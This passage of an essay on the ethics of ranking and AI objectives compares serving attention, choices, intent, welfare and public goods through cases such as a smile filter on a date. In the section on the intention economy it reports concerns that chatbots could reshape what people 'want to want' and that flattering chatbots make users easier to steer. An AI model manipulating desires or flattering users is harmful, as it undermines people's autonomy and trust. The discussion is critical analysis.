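Now suppose half of the people who aren't keen use a filter that always shows a broad smile. As a group, people who aren't keen will then appear to smile broadly on 60% of dates, as often as keen people do, and the chance that someone who appears to smile broadly is keen falls to 50%. Because a broad smile is no longer evidence of interest, keen people who use no filter have lost a way of showing theirs, even though every filter did what its user wanted.

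The other cases also affect third parties. In the quarrel, the mother needs somebody to look after her at the weekend, whatever tone her children take. If the late-night viewer drives to work at six, how much he slept affects the safety of everyone else on the road.

### Attention as a public question

Lazar rejects the rule that platforms should serve each user's wishes, rather than treating these harms as exceptions to it. Platforms decide who gets people's attention, and Lazar argues that dividing a scarce resource among people of equal moral standing is a matter of justice, which private wishes can't settle.

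Lazar's first reason is that giving users what they want has meant ranking for engagement, and has failed. His second is that users' preferences come partly from the platforms they use. The first has less force against an intent objective, which is meant to look beyond careless clicks, but the second applies fully. Lazar adds that a user's consent can't justify harm to people who haven't consented, and that one person can't change which network everybody else is on.

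He also describes harms that arise from acts which are almost harmless one at a time. In one example, 1,000 people each press a button that has a 1-in-1,000 chance of flooding a tank with a man trapped inside. Each can say that pressing it probably made no difference. But if the chances are independent, the probability that the tank floods is

$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 63\%$$

In another version, each button adds one litre of water, and the man drowns if the tank holds more than 700. Lazar compares a platform to the tank because it combines small acts into something serious. Suppose the sister's furious post reaches forty relatives and each writes a mild rebuke to her brother. He experiences a pile-on that nobody intended, and a designer who checked each message against its writer's intent would find nothing wrong.

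Under Lazar's alternative, speakers should have a fair opportunity to reach people, much as applicants should have a fair opportunity to get a job. Talent and effort may affect how many people they reach, but race and sex shouldn't. Platforms should also make sure that already disadvantaged groups in the audience don't get a worse service.

Lazar also wants platforms to support a public good he calls *civic robustness*. A society has it to the extent that people subject to power can find one another, learn what the powerful are doing and hold them to account. A feed cannot provide this to a user just by following her instructions, because civic robustness depends on other people being well informed too. It also depends on enough trust and toleration for people to act together, though the ranking experiments on polarization suggest that changing a feed affects these attitudes only slightly.

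The main difficulty is who should decide. A company that pursued its own idea of the public good would have even more control over public debate, and Lazar doubts that businesses funded by advertising are suited to the role. He recognises that governments often threaten free communication too. He says that even an AI system that distributed attention perfectly would need some right to do so.

Lazar's answer is to favour goods that are useful to people whatever else they want, such as accurate information, and to seek democratic authority for choices that remain controversial. This principle is reasonable, but it doesn't specify what an engineer should put in the ranking formula. He says platforms should find ways to measure these goods, and admits this will be hard.

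### When companies trade in intent

Even if following intent were the right aim, a platform would have to collect a great deal of information about what people want. Yaqub Chaudhary and Jonnie Penn of the University of Cambridge warn about this in *Beware the Intention Economy* (2024), which defines the intention economy as "a digital marketplace for commodified signals of 'intent'" (quoted by Fast Company Middle East). Advertisers already pay for people's attention. In the market Chaudhary and Penn foresee, companies would also pay to learn what people are planning and to influence it.

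The viewer's request for an early night, for example, reveals that he wants to sleep, and the app's records show that he keeps failing to. In Susser and colleagues' terms, he has told the platform where he is vulnerable. A company selling sleeping pills might pay for that information, and so might a gambling site looking for tired people with poor self-control.

In a passage reproduced in *LLMs, Chatbots*, Chaudhary and Penn also worry that language models could influence what people "want to want", a phrase they take from Williams (2018). Wanting to want something is close to what Frankfurt calls a second-order desire. If a chatbot can change those desires, someone who reflects carefully on what he wants may find only desires the chatbot gave him. In *The Hammer Shapes the Mind*, Mishra connects this with flattering chatbots, arguing that people are easier to steer when a system agrees with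 everything they say.

Some of the evidence that such a market is forming is thin. According to *AI-driven ‘intention economy’ might manipulate user decisions*, Chaudhary and Penn cite OpenAI's 2023 request for data that "expresses human intention". This shows that the company wanted training data, but not that anybody was selling individual users' plans. Chaudhary also mentions CICERO, a Meta system that plays the board game Diplomacy by inferring other players' intentions and persuading them, but this is very different from an advertising market. SciTechDaily reports that Penn himself says these developments aren't necessarily bad.

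The danger is real even if the market doesn't exist yet, because a company that gets better at measuring intent also gets better at exploiting it. But this is an objection to how a company uses its records. The company could keep the viewer's bedtime on his own phone, use it only to stop the feed, and delete it in the morning.

### Welfare, or intent within limits

A platform could aim directly at welfare, meaning how well people's lives go. This would justify stopping a tired viewer's feed without being asked, and it would count the harm to the woman receiving threats. However, the company would have to judge what is good for millions of strangers, so the objection to paternalism applies in full. It would also make mistakes, such as stopping the feed at 1 a.m. for a nurse who has just finished a late shift and is using that time as her evening.

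A more modest proposal is to keep intent as the aim and limit how far a system may go in serving it:

- Consent: the system doesn't change a person's words, face or voice without her agreement.
- Disclosure: it doesn't mislead other people about something that matters to them without telling them.
- Harm: it doesn't help anyone to seriously harm others.

The rule on disclosure is the hardest to apply. Few people want a notice about every corrected comma, and a label can make a sincere apology seem colder. One workable test is whether knowing about the change would make the recipient reconsider a decision he is making. The man on the date might well reconsider if he learned that the warm smile came from software. The brother probably wouldn't, as long as he still learns from the gentle message that his sister needs a weekend off. But if the message leads him to think she isn't angry, and he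 decides to cancel again because of that, he has been misled about something important.

The filter differs from dressing up or choosing flattering light for a date, because the man expects those and can allow for them, but he doesn't know about the filter. If he starts to suspect that everyone uses one, he will trust honest smiles less.

The limit on harm also requires judgement. The furious message will hurt the brother, but adults are entitled to tell each other that they are angry, though not to threaten each other. Most cases between anger and threats are harder to judge, and Lazar's question of who should decide applies to them too. Intent within limits still requires controversial judgements, but in fewer cases than a welfare objective would.

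### The three cases compared

The table shows what each position would recommend in the three cases.

| Position | Angry message | Feed at 1 a.m. | Smile filter on a date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise attention | Favour the version likely to get more replies | Keep playing | Keep the filter if it makes people talk longer or come back |
| Respect people's choices | Let her send either version | Keep playing, unless he has set a lock | Let her use it, though he has had no choice in the matter |
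| Follow intent | Ask what she wants her brother to know | Stop, or ask whether he has changed his mind | No clear answer: it serves her aim and defeats his |
| Promote welfare | Favour the version that is better for everyone affected | Stop if he needs the sleep, even if he never asked | Depends on whether both are better off in the long run |
| Promote public goods | Protect the privacy of the exchange | Consider what such feeds do to public life | Little to say about one date, but a reason to keep smiles trustworthy |
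| Intent within limits | Ask her, but refuse to help with threats | Stop as he asked, with a way to continue | Tell him or turn it off |

The positions agree more than their defenders might expect. If the viewer has set a lock, respect for his choices, fidelity to his intent and concern for his welfare all support stopping the feed. Only an attention objective gives the platform a reason to continue it. In the case of the message, respect for the sister's choices and fidelity to her intent both require the tool to show her any new wording before sending it. Concern for welfare usually supports this too, because she knows her brother better than the software does.

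Even more people would object if the dating company had switched on the filter without telling either person. The woman wouldn't have chosen the filter, it might not match what she wanted to express, and it would mislead the man. The company could defend it only by pointing to longer conversations or how much people enjoyed them.

Supporters of these positions still disagree about the woman who chose the filter herself. Those who put her choices first would let her keep it hidden, but those who also count the man's interest in the truth would not.

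The objectives also conflict when a viewer who has never mentioned sleep is still watching at 1 a.m. A welfare objective could justify stopping his feed, while respect for his choices would let it run. To follow his intent, the app would have to ask him, and since he is in a poor position to answer at that hour, it could ask at breakfast what he wants it to do that night.
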